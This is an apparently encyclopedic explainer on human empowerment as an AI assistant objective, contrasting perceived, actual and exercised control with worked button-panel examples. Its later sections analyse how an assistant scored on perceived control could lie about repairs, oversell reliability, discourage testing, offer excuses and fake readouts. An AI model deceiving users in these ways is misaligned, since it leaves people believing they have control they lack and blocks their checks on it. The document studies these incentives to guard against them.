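# Perceived and actual control in objectives that tell an AI assistant to empower humans

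## Human empowerment as an objective for an AI assistant

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI assistants. An assistant with this objective acts to keep a person's influence over the future as large as possible. It does not try to work out what the person wants, and it leaves them to decide how to use that influence. "Empowerment" here is a technical term for a quantity, measured in bits, that artificial-life researchers introduced in 2005 to describe how much an animal or a robot can affect what it will later perceive. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since applied the same quantity to people.

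An assistant can increase someone's influence by moving a heavy box out of their way. It can also change what people think their actions will do, and which actions they take, by telling them things or withholding them. Some versions of the empowerment score depend on these beliefs and choices, so an assistant might raise the score by misleading someone or selectively leaving out information, without giving them any more real control. How vulnerable a version is to this depends on the details of its formula.

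### Channels, mutual information and capacity

In information theory, a channel is a table of probabilities that gives, for each input, the chance of each output. On a panel where pressing one of four buttons lights one of four lamps, the buttons are the inputs and the lamps are the outputs, so the table has four rows and four columns. If every button reliably lights its own lamp, each row has a single 1 and three 0s.

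Mutual information measures how much, on average, the output reveals about the input. Write A for the button and S for the lamp. Let p(a) be the probability that the person presses button a, p(s|a) the table's entry for lamp s after button a, and p(s) the overall chance of lamp s. Then

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ ( p(s|a) / p(s) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of button and lamp. The ratio compares how likely the lamp was after this particular button with how likely it was anyway. When the two are equal, the lamp is no evidence about the button and the logarithm is zero.

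If the person presses each button a quarter of the time, the ratio on the working panel is always 1 / (1/4) = 4. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the mutual information is 2 bits. The lamps always show which button the person pressed, and identifying one of four equally likely buttons without them would take two yes-or-no questions. If all four buttons light the same lamp instead, the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the mutual information is 0 bits.

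Mutual information depends on the person's habits as well as the wiring. If someone only ever presses the first button, it is 0 bits even on the working panel, because the observer already knows the answer. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(a) could produce. It depends only on the table, so it is 2 bits for the working panel and 0 for the rewired one, whoever is pressing the buttons.

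In one intermediate case, the third and fourth buttons share a lamp. Pressing all four buttons equally often then yields 1.5 bits, but the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, reached by pressing them so that each of the three lamps lights a third of the time. In another case, each button lights its own lamp half the time and otherwise lights one of the four lamps at random, which lowers the capacity from 2 bits to about 0.45. For more complicated tables, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by weighting all inputs equally and repeatedly shifts weight toward the more informative ones.

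### The original definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were looking for one utility function that could serve any organism. Sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and the common thread they saw was that each brings more options. They also had a precedent from the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players started to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. A bare count of actions is too crude, though, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have many. Channel capacity handles both problems. Their definition is

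empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors register once the sequence is over.

In a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. Suppose a robot in a grid maze can step in four directions or stay put. In the middle of an open floor it can reach five squares in one step, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. Over five steps it has 3,125 possible action sequences, but only the number of different squares where it could end up counts. The designer chooses the horizon n, and a different horizon can change which places score well.

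The maximum in the formula is used to score a state, though it is easy to misread as a prediction of what the agent will do there. An agent that maximises empowerment computes a score for each state it could move to, using the most informative way of acting from there, and moves to the state with the best score. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of such an agent at the edge of a cliff. The option of jumping may add to the score of standing there, but the agent does not jump, because it would have few options at the bottom. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximising way of acting "a device for scoring the state". A person who loves the first lamp and never touches the other buttons still has 2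 bits of empowerment at the working panel.

### From the agent's own options to a human partner's

Klyubin and colleagues described an agent that seeks its own empowerment. Salge and Polani instead had a robot choose the actions but scored them by a human's options. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. Robots have no firm grasp of a word like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute, so Salge and Polani looked for a substitute that needs no language. They proposed three capacities. The capacity from the robot's actions to its own sensors stands in for self-preservation, and the capacity from the human's actions to the human's sensors stands in for protection. The capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors is meant to keep the robot within the human's reach and responsive.

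In their simulation of the protective score, a person stands near a laser beam that bars the way. The robot can safely block the beam with its body, but it has no programmed rule about lasers and isn't told where the person wants to go. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, since the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot is so close that it obstructs the person's steps, and it doesn't change with the robot's position when the robot is too far away to make a difference. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when the person is close enough to cross.

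This is a proof of principle in a toy world, and Salge and Polani say that their heuristics are not a complete account of ethical behaviour. The robot needs a decent model of what the person can do and perceive. It also needs to look far enough ahead. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would also resist any restriction that reduces people's freedom now and benefits them later, as environmental laws do.

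### Helping without knowing the goal

The main attraction of empowerment as an objective is that the assistant does not need to know what the person wants. The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches what someone does and infers their goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that this fails when people act in ways the assistant's model does not predict, or when the true goal is not among the candidates it considers. In their example, a robot operates four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that relies on goal inference wrongly concludes that the goal is B, while one that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not add to the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

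Du and colleagues gave their assistant an ordinary reward for general matters such as avoiding collisions, plus the person's estimated empowerment multiplied by a weight. In a grid world, a simulated person tried to walk to a goal, and the assistant could move blocks that were too heavy for the person. In one set of 100 trials, the person started with blocks on all four sides. An assistant that inferred the person's goal always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither was right, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the real goal, and the person then stood beside it, giving the assistant no further evidence. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but averaged 4.8 steps to the goal, compared with 2.6 for goal inference when one of the two candidates was right.

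Calculating capacity in continuous settings takes a lot of computation, so Du and colleagues used a proxy for a test with real people. From each state, they simulated a few random action sequences and measured the variance of the final positions, reasoning that a state offers a lot of control if many different endings can be reached from it. Twenty participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, alongside a software copilot that could not see where the flags were. Participants landed 33% of the time when the copilot's training reward included the proxy and 17% when it did not.

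That is a sizeable gain, but it is weaker evidence for empowerment itself than it appears to be. In a noisy world, variance can be high even when capacity is low. For example, a panel that lights a random lamp whichever button someone presses has varied outcomes but zero capacity. Du and colleagues say that their proxy assumes noise is uniform and small. The better landing rate also does not establish how much control the players had. Their comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but somewhat limited their own use of the side thrusters. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

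The argument for goal-free assistance applies well beyond games. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more options, so an assistant that expands someone's options should help them whatever they want and however often they change their mind. The boldest advocates conclude that a safe AI would not have to learn human values in detail, because empowering people would be enough. Du and colleagues' own results are a reason for caution. Goal inference did better where the goals were few and known. When the weight on empowerment was set too high, the copilot overrode a player who was trying to land and hovered instead, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

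Later proposals also aim to empower humans but measure empowerment differently. Myers and colleagues (2024) and Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, score the actual influence of a particular person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that capacity ignores people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals, and score goal attainment instead.

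### Where the human's mind enters the formula

The formal definition of empowerment uses only a table of probabilities and a maximum, but a person's mind can still affect the result through what they can sense, what they believe their actions do, and how they choose. An assistant that talks to people or controls what they see can influence all three to some extent, and those changes can affect the number it is trying to maximise.

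The original definition by Klyubin and colleagues counts an agent's influence only as far as the agent perceives it. If you can make a certain neuron fire but never perceive any effect, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could notice it. When the score measures someone else's empowerment, a designer has to decide which of that person's senses to include, and Salge and Polani note that this decision determines which of the person's capacities the robot will protect. An assistant can also exploit the dependence on perception. If S is what appears on the person's screen, an assistant that controls the screen can show a different message after each button press and get the full 2 bits, even if the buttons do nothing else. Du and colleagues avoid this particular problem by defining S as the state of the world.

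Beliefs affect empowerment through the probabilities used to calculate it. An agent that computes its own empowerment has to take these from its own model of the world, so Salge and colleagues warn that the quality of the model can skew the value. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, work through a case with a simulated agent in a small maze. It can go left, go right or consult a cue. There is cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, but the agent does not know which is where. Left and right therefore look the same to it, so it has two distinguishable options, or 1 bit of empowerment. Once it has seen the cue, all three actions have different expected results and its empowerment rises to 1.58 bits, although the maze has not changed. The cue was truthful, so the agent really was better placed, but a false cue that the agent believed would have produced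 the same value, because the calculation uses only the agent's beliefs.

If a designer drops the maximum and measures what people actually do, the score depends on their choices. Wilson and colleagues borrow an example from football. A player with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open net a player who wants a goal has one real option, so the score for actual behaviour is lower. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with a hiker, who can stay on the summit with every trail available or set off down one trail or another. A score based on actual behaviour rises when that behaviour becomes more varied and its effects easier to tell apart. An assistant could therefore raise the score from 0 bits to 2 by persuading the person who loves the first lamp to press the four buttons at random, even though they would then get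 the lamp they wanted only a quarter of the time.

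## Perceived, actual and exercised control defined

To score a person's control over a panel of buttons, a designer needs a table of what the buttons do and a rule for how the person presses them. The table can list the buttons' real effects or the effects the person expects. The rule can be the person's own habit or the most informative possible way of pressing the buttons.

### The three formulas

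Let W be the true channel, so that W(s|a) is the real probability of outcome s after action a. Let V be the channel the person believes is the true one. For any channel T and way of acting p, let I(p, T) be the mutual information between action and outcome, and let C(T) be the capacity of T.

If π stands for the probabilities with which the person really chooses each action, then

actual control = C(W) = max over p of I(p, W),

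perceived control = C(V) = max over p of I(p, V),

exercised control = I(π, W).

Exercised control cannot exceed actual control, because C(W) is the maximum over ways of acting and π is one of them. The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to give an agent a lower bound on its capacity. The agent gets the bound by measuring the information in its own behaviour, which is called "on-policy empowerment". No such inequality relates perceived control to the other scores. A person can believe anything about the buttons, so C(V) can be higher than C(W), lower than it or equal to it. The only upper limit on C(V) is the logarithm of the number of actions or outcomes the person thinks there are, whichever is smaller.

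The gap between actual and exercised control depends on what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random tables with eight actions and five outcomes. Their simulated person was equally likely to want any one of the five outcomes, and took the action with the best chance of producing it. Actual control averaged 0.585 bits and exercised control 0.497 bits, or 85% as much. This set-up favours a small gap because the person might want any of the outcomes. The exercised control also comes entirely from variation in the person's goal. If the goal never varies, the person always takes the same action, and exercised control is zero however reliably the action works. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the formula measures variation in actions that reaches the outcome, which is not "the amount of control the human exerted".

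An assistant can affect W as well as the person's beliefs and choices, because W describes the world with the assistant in it. For example, if the assistant disconnects a button half the time, that button's row in the table changes. The person's habits π usually follow from their beliefs and goals, so a change in V tends to change π and, through it, exercised control.

### Other names for the same quantities

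The literature on empowerment has several vocabularies for these scores, and some of the words clash. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separated the potential flow of information, which is the most an agent could send through its actions, from the actual flow that its behaviour produces. Ji and colleagues take over this distinction as "potential" and "effective" empowerment. Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), also use "effective empowerment" for exercised control, and give a version for interactions that last many steps:

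effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state then, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to influence at later times and also determines how far ahead s⁺ tends to be. E is the average over what happens when the person and the assistant behave as they really do.

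Myers and colleagues chose this score partly because it is easier to estimate than capacity. It can be estimated from samples of real behaviour, without working out what the person could have done instead. They also consider it better targeted, because it measures only the person's influence over the states they tend to visit.

In *A guide to constructs of control*, Skinner (1996) analysed more than 100 psychological terms for control, using a framework that separates objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. C(W) and C(V) correspond fairly well to objective and subjective control. Exercised control has no close counterpart in this framework, because an observer can calculate it from a log of actions and outcomes without asking what the person experienced.

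Wilson and colleagues come closest to the definitions above. They call empowerment objective when the table holds the environment's true probabilities, which gives C(W), and subjective when it holds the agent's beliefs, which gives C(V). Their term "actual empowerment" can be misleading, because it means the influence that remains once an agent's preferences have narrowed its choices. It is therefore related to exercised control, not to C(W). In their maze, a simulated agent that loves cheese always scores 0 on actual empowerment because it always makes the same choices, even though those choices reliably lead to cheese.

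Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", meaning what the agent can actually do, given that some of its beliefs may be wrong and that its goals restrict its choices. This differs from both what the environment permits and what the agent believes. They acknowledge that they have no operational definition of true empowerment, and use perceived control in their experiment.

### When true information raises perceived control

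In the experiment with the cheese, the shock and the cue, the agent's perceived control is 1 bit at the start, when left and right look the same to it, and log₂ 3 (1.585) bits once it has seen the cue.

If the agent skips the cue and goes left or right, it lands in a trap, where it sees the same thing whatever it does. Even if it sees cheese there, its perceived control is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Wilson and colleagues had set the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions to the true probabilities, so the rise from 1 to 1.585 bits reflects real information. Whether actual control also rose depends on what W describes. If W covers all mazes of this kind, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side, then C(W) and C(V) both start at 1 bit and rise together. If W instead describes one particular maze, with the cheese already on the left, then the three actions had three different results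 from the start, so C(W) was 1.585 bits all along and the cue improved only the agent's knowledge. For a panel whose wires are already in place, W is most naturally the table for those wires.

The maze illustrates a general result from *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), that observing the context in which an agent acts never lowers its empowerment on average, since the agent could always ignore what it observed. Salge and colleagues rank the cases: capacity with no information about the current state is at most the capacity with partial information, which is at most the capacity with full information. Klyubin and colleagues use "objective" for the case of full information and "subjective" for an agent that has only its own sensory history. In these terms, the agent in the maze starts with 1.585 bits of objective empowerment and 1 bit of subjective empowerment, although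 it has no false beliefs.

Learning the truth can lower a person's perceived control even when it raises the average. Suppose a panel is equally likely to work properly or to light the first lamp whichever button someone presses. A person who knows only this has about 0.81 bits of perceived control. Finding out which panel they have raises their score to 2 bits if it works properly and lowers it to 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 bit.

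### Limited senses and false beliefs

A person can fail to notice what their actions do, or can notice it and still expect the wrong thing. The words "perceived" and "subjective" can blur these two problems, which Capdepuy distinguishes. An agent's knowledge of its surroundings may be limited even when an outside observer calculates its capacity from the exact probabilities. An agent that calculates its own capacity must also deal with errors in its own estimates.

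The ambiguity goes back to the beginning of the field. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) described empowerment as the "perceived amount of influence or control" an agent has over the world. But its formula doesn't include the agent's beliefs. It uses the world's true dynamics and measures the agent's influence on its own sensor readings, so "perceivable" would be a better word than "perceived". In the notation above, the formula is C(W) with the outcomes restricted to sensor readings.

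Their experiment with a box shows how much the sensor matters. An agent on an infinite grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. It can therefore reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits wherever it starts.

Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent pushes by walking into it. The box moves the same way whatever the agent's sensor reports. When the sensor reports only the agent's position, the score is still 5.93 bits everywhere, because the box never hinders the agent and doesn't affect its readings. When the sensor also reports the box's position, the score rises as the agent gets closer to the box, up to 7.79 bits. The agent can now distinguish two walks that end in the same cell if they leave the box in different places, which gives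 it roughly 220 distinguishable endings in the best position instead of 61.

By contrast, a box that the agent cannot move blocks some paths, so the score falls to as little as 5.86 bits near the box, whether or not the sensor reports the box's position.

These figures also show the effect of a false belief. Suppose an agent sees the pushable box but thinks it is fixed to the ground. It would use the table for the immovable box and get a perceived control of between 5.86 and 5.93 bits, while its actual control would be as high as 7.79 bits. Pushing the box once would correct this mistake, but an agent that cannot sense the box would not learn that it moves, however often it pushed. An assistant could help that agent by giving it a way to sense the box, which would raise C(W) when outcomes are sensor readings. Telling the mistaken agent that the box moves would raise only C(V).

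False beliefs can make an agent underestimate its control in places it has barely visited. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes an agent that has explored part of its environment too little to predict what its actions do there. The agent may mistake its ignorance for noise in the environment, conclude that it would have little control there, and stay away. It would do better in the long run to explore the area and correct its model.

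The choice of what counts as an outcome can also hide the effect of beliefs. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its own position as well as the reward and the cue, so there are 24 possible combinations of observations. Going left and going right then lead to different outcomes merely because the agent ends up in different places. Wilson and colleagues point out that empowerment is already at its maximum at the first step in this version, so the cue cannot raise it. They built a smaller maze without the position readings, and suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. This would remove the irrelevant distinctions, but the designer would need to know something about what the agent wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

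### The four panels

Four panels make it easier to compare the scores. Each has four buttons and four lamps, and the person can see all the lamps, so limited senses don't affect the scores.

On the working panel, each button lights its own lamp, as the person expects. On the dummy panel, every button lights lamp 1, but the person thinks each has a different effect. On the hidden panel, the buttons work properly, but the person thinks that buttons 2, 3 and 4 all light lamp 2. They see no reason to use all three, so they press only buttons 1 and 2, equally often. On the scrambled panel, each button lights a different lamp, but never the one the person expects. The person presses all four buttons equally often on every panel except the hidden one.

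| Panel | Lamps that buttons 1, 2, 3, 4 light | Lamps the person expects | Actual control, C(W) | Perceived control, C(V) | Exercised control, I(π, W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dummy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Hidden | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Scrambled | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

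None of the tables involves chance, so actual control is the logarithm of the number of different lamps the buttons light, and perceived control is the logarithm of the number the person thinks they light. On the hidden panel, the person lights lamp 1 half the time and lamp 2 the other half, so exercised control is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The person overestimates their control at the dummy panel, where they believe in 2 bits that do not exist, and underestimates it at the hidden panel, where they overlook 1 bit that does. If the person at the hidden panel instead knew that the wiring was sound but could not tell lamps 2, 3 and 4 apart, and outcomes were limited to what they can see, actual and perceived control would both be 1 bit.

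The table describes each panel before the person has learned anything from using it. Some of these false beliefs would not last long. At the scrambled panel, any button press lights an unexpected lamp, and at the dummy panel every button except the first does. The false belief at the hidden panel would last longer, because the person presses buttons 1 and 2, sees lamps 1 and 2 light up as expected, and gets no hint that buttons 3 and 4 do anything else. In real systems, the other false beliefs can also persist if the effects of an action arrive late, happen out of sight or reach the person only through a readout that someone else could fake.

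The hidden panel also shows why "true empowerment" is hard to define. An obvious definition is the amount of information produced in W by the way of pressing that would be most informative if V were correct. This does not yield a single number, because the person's beliefs give no reason to choose between ways of pressing that produce different amounts of information in W. If V were correct, buttons 2, 3 and 4 would all do the same thing, so any way of pressing that used button 1 half the time would be equally good. In the real wiring, someone who uses button 2 for all the other presses produces 1 bit, while someone who spreads them evenly over buttons 2, 3 and 4 produces 1.79 bits.

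### Why the scrambled panel scores like the working one

None of the three scores distinguishes the scrambled panel from the working one. A person who wants lamp 3 presses button 3, which lights lamp 3 on the working panel but lamp 4 on the scrambled one. Mutual information is the same for both panels because it measures how well the outcome identifies the action, and an observer who knows the wiring can infer the button from lamp 4 as easily as from lamp 3. Relabeling the lamps only reorders the terms of the sum.

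C(V) and C(W) can therefore be equal even when someone's beliefs are wrong. If V and W are the same table, they have the same capacity, but two tables can also have the same capacity and differ in every row. At the scrambled panel, the person is wrong about all four buttons, yet the gap between perceived and actual control is zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for the information that outcomes carry about a person's goal. Their smallest example has two possible goals. The proper interface delivers the person's goal 90% of the time and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. A scrambled interface delivers the other goal 90% of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal from either interface, but the person succeeds 90% of the time with the proper one and never with the scrambled one. Distinguishing them requires a score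 that measures whether people get what they are trying to get, which is the idea behind goal attainment.

The same problem had already come up in interface design. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) note in *First Contact* that randomly rearranging the keys on a keyboard preserves the information that passes from the user's commands to the next state of the world, since each key still types exactly one character, but would probably make the keyboard much harder to use. They assume that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, because they get confused or try one key after another. They therefore add a term for how closely the user's commands depend on the current state. The total is the mutual information between a command and the pair of states before and after it.

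Reddy and colleagues tested this score on 540,000 examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing video games through various interfaces. Its average rank correlation with task success was 0.43, and in each of the five domains people did best with the interface that scored highest. These results are useful evidence about interfaces that visibly confuse people, but not about the scrambled panel as described, where the person isn't confused. If a sign shows which lamp to light and the person presses the matching button every time, their commands depend on the situation just as closely as they would with the working panel. The added term and the total are therefore the same for both panels, even though the person using the scrambled one lights the wrong lamp every time.

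## How scoring beliefs rewards an illusion of control

At a broken panel, an assistant that maximises perceived control can raise its score by repairing the wiring or by convincing the person that the wiring is fine. The case against the objective runs as follows:

1. The assistant's score is C(V), the capacity of the channel the person believes in.
2. The assistant can change V without changing W, the true channel.
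3. Changing V sometimes costs less than changing W.
4. The policy with the best score may therefore leave the person with a dummy panel that they think works.

Suppose the person knows that all four buttons light lamp 1, so perceived and actual control are both 0 bits. The person believes whatever the assistant says, and the designer subtracts 0.5 from the assistant's score for a repair and 0.1 for a message. If the score measures perceived control, repairing the panel and announcing it nets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, while announcing a repair that never happened nets 1.9. A silent repair nets −0.5, because the person still thinks every button lights lamp 1. If the score measured actual control, C(W), the silent repair would net 1.5 and the lie −0.1.

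The assistant can prefer the lie even without an explicit penalty for effort, because a repair that takes ten rounds gives up ten rounds of score, and some panels can't be repaired. A person can also believe they have more control than even the best wiring could provide. Four buttons that each light one lamp provide at most 2 bits, but someone who believes that a long press turns the lamp red thinks they have eight distinguishable actions, or 3 bits.

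### Why a designer might score beliefs

Most of the assistants described so far use some version of the true channel. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a drawback of maximising this channel's capacity is that the robot would not model human beliefs at all. People plan better when they know how a robot will respond, but this objective would give the robot no reason to make binding commitments. An option that nobody knows about is also of little use, so a designer could reasonably want beliefs to count.

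A designer might also put C(V) into the objective by accident, for instance by asking users how much control they have and training the assistant to raise their answers. The literature's wording makes this mistake easy, as when *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) describes empowerment as the control an agent "has and perceives", as if these were one quantity. Unlike C(V), *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower their users, counts inaccurate beliefs about reality as a form of disempowerment.

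### How far talk can change beliefs

A false assurance works only on someone who trusts it. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses a sender who knows the truth but cares only about how the receiver responds, like a salesperson on commission or an assistant that scores C(V). If the receiver understands the motive, every message the sender uses in equilibrium must have the same payoff, since otherwise the sender would always choose the one with the highest payoff. The assistant would say that every panel works if people believed it, so people who know its objective learn nothing from the claim.

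Some honest communication is still possible. Suppose there are two panels and the person knows that exactly one works. The assistant gets the same score whichever one it names, so it gains nothing by lying. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a similar case, in which a seller wants a sale but doesn't mind which product the buyer chooses. With talk alone, the seller does best by telling the buyer which product is best for them.

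In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) find a related limit in a model of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common training method, people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. The raters in the model see only part of what the system did and judge it by what they believe happened. If a rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, the rater's beliefs about its performance would be right on average, so an assistant could not inflate them. But an assistant can mislead someone who takes a confident statement at face value.

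### When the objective rewards honest teaching

Now suppose the assistant can't talk and can change the person's beliefs only by pressing buttons in front of them. At the hidden panel, it can press buttons 3 and 4 to show that they light lamps 3 and 4. Perceived control then rises from 1 bit to 2 and the person's beliefs become correct, so in this case the objective rewards honest teaching.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a more general reason. In its model, a sender designs a test and cannot distort or conceal the result, and a receiver updates correctly. The receiver's average belief after the test must equal their belief before it, so the sender cannot make the receiver more optimistic on average. It can only choose how much the test separates good cases from bad ones. Full disclosure is best for the sender when its payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs,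 meaning that the payoff from an intermediate belief is never higher than the average payoff from the extremes it lies between.

C(V) has this property, so learning the truth never lowers perceived control on average. Someone who believes the panel has a 30% chance of working and a 70% chance of being a dummy has 0.48 bits of perceived control. A test that settles the question raises their average perceived control to 0.6 bits.

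A cruder score, such as the number of people who agree that they control their panel, would not have this protection. Suppose people agree if they think their panel is at least 50% likely to work. If 30 of 100 panels work, the assistant can design a test that all 30 pass, along with 30 of the 70 dummies. Anyone whose panel passes is right to conclude that it has a 50% chance of working, so 60 people agree, although only 30 have any control. These numbers match Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, in which a prosecutor gets a rational judge to convict 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty. If the score were C(V), the same test would average only 0.48 bits, so the assistant would prefer the complete test.

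This argument assumes that the assistant commits to a test before it knows the answer. An assistant that already knows it is at a dummy would rather not demonstrate anything. If the person infers nothing from its silence, they keep the 0.48 bits of perceived control that a demonstration would have removed. The assistant also has no reason to correct someone at the scrambled panel, whose perceived control is already at its maximum.

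### Real options that the person doubts

C(V) counts a real option only once the person believes in it. If someone thinks a working panel is dead, their perceived control is 0 bits, and the assistant's score doesn't rise if it keeps the wiring working. The assistant could even remove control without lowering its score. At the hidden panel, it could rewire buttons 3 and 4 to light lamp 2, which is what the person already believes they do. Actual control would fall from 2 bits to 1, while perceived control would stay at 1 bit.

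An assistant that has built something useful thus has a strong incentive to persuade people that it works, and also to exaggerate how well it works. Suppose the buttons on a panel light their own lamps 80% of the time and otherwise light nothing. The panel gives its user 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits of actual control. Convincing a doubter of exactly this raises their perceived control from 0 to 1.6 bits, but convincing them that the buttons never fail raises it to 2 bits, so overselling the panel earns the assistant an extra 0.4 bits.

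Persuasion can also be wasteful when the message is true. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs a software package, and the log stays empty if the installation succeeds. A sceptical rater therefore suspects that the assistant skipped the job. Training then favours a setting that fills the log with detail, even though the rater would prefer not to read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the system sacrifices real performance so that people underestimate it less. The opposite fault is deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better because people overestimate it more. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults. Their raters judge general performance, not control, but C(V) is open to the same faults because it also scores what a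 person believes.

### Whether experience corrects the illusion

The main reply is that illusions of control don't last, because people press the buttons, see what happens and revise their beliefs. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent's subjective empowerment comes closer to its objective empowerment as its beliefs become more accurate, and they expect exploration to raise it. If people correct their beliefs quickly enough, an assistant that maximises C(V) over a long period should end up taking C(W) into account.

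A worked example shows how much this reply achieves. Take a dead panel on which no lamp ever lights. The person is 90% sure that it works, and believes that even a working button fails 20% of the time, in which case nothing lights. A failed press is therefore 20% likely if the panel works and certain if it is dead. By Bayes' rule, one failed press lowers their confidence to

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.64.

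A second failure lowers it to 26% and a third to 7%.

Perceived control falls along with confidence. The person expects a button to light its own lamp with probability 0.8 times their confidence, and otherwise to light nothing. The capacity of such a table is 2 bits times the probability of success, so their perceived control starts at 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 bits. It drops to 1.03 bits after one failure, 0.42 after two and 0.11 after three.

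If the person presses a button every round, the assistant earns about 3 bits in total from the illusion, however long it waits. With a working panel, it would earn up to 1.6 bits every round. A patient assistant would therefore choose the repair unless the repair carried a very large penalty, so the reply succeeds, but only if the person keeps testing the panel. If they never press a button, the assistant keeps earning 1.44 bits a round from the illusion, and a working panel would add at most 0.16 bits a round.

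The objective therefore rewards an assistant for preventing tests of the dead panel, since stopping the first press avoids a loss of 0.41 bits in the next round. If the panel works, the assistant would instead gain 0.05 bits on average from a test, because a lit lamp would remove the person's last doubts. If the assistant discouraged testing, someone who knew this could take it as a warning that the panel may be dead, but someone who didn't might follow the advice and leave the buttons alone.

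The assistant could also protect the illusion by saying that the buttons are unreliable, which makes a failed press weaker evidence that the panel is dead. But a belief that the buttons are unreliable itself lowers C(V). The table compares the original belief with the failure rate that would give the assistant its highest score after each number of failed presses.

| Failed presses | Confidence if the person expects 20% failures | Perceived control | Best failure rate for the assistant | Perceived control at that rate |
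|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.44 bits | 0% | 1.80 bits |
| 1 | 64% | 1.03 bits | 24% | 1.04 bits |
| 2 | 26% | 0.42 bits | 43% | 0.71 bits |
| 3 | 7% | 0.11 bits | 55% | 0.54 bits |

Even the best excuse of this kind only slows the decline. An excuse about a single press works much better. If the person believes that the power happened to be off at that moment, the failure is no evidence about the panel and gives them no reason to expect more failures. Their confidence stays at 90% and their perceived control at 1.44 bits. The assistant loses nothing by telling one such excuse, though a long run of them should arouse suspicion.

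### Faked readouts

Experience cannot correct an illusion if the assistant controls what people experience. Suppose the lamps are in another room and the person watches them on a screen. When the person presses button 3, no lamp lights, but the assistant makes the screen show lamp 3 lit. The person thinks a dead panel could never do this, so their confidence that the panel works rises from 90% to 100%, and their perceived control rises from 1.44 to 1.6 bits.

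Someone who suspects that the screen is faked still cannot find out by pressing more buttons. They expect a working panel to fail one press in five, so a perfect record would look suspicious, but a careful assistant would make the screen show failures at that rate. The results would then be equally likely from a working panel with an accurate screen and a dead panel with a faked one, so they would not change the person's suspicion.

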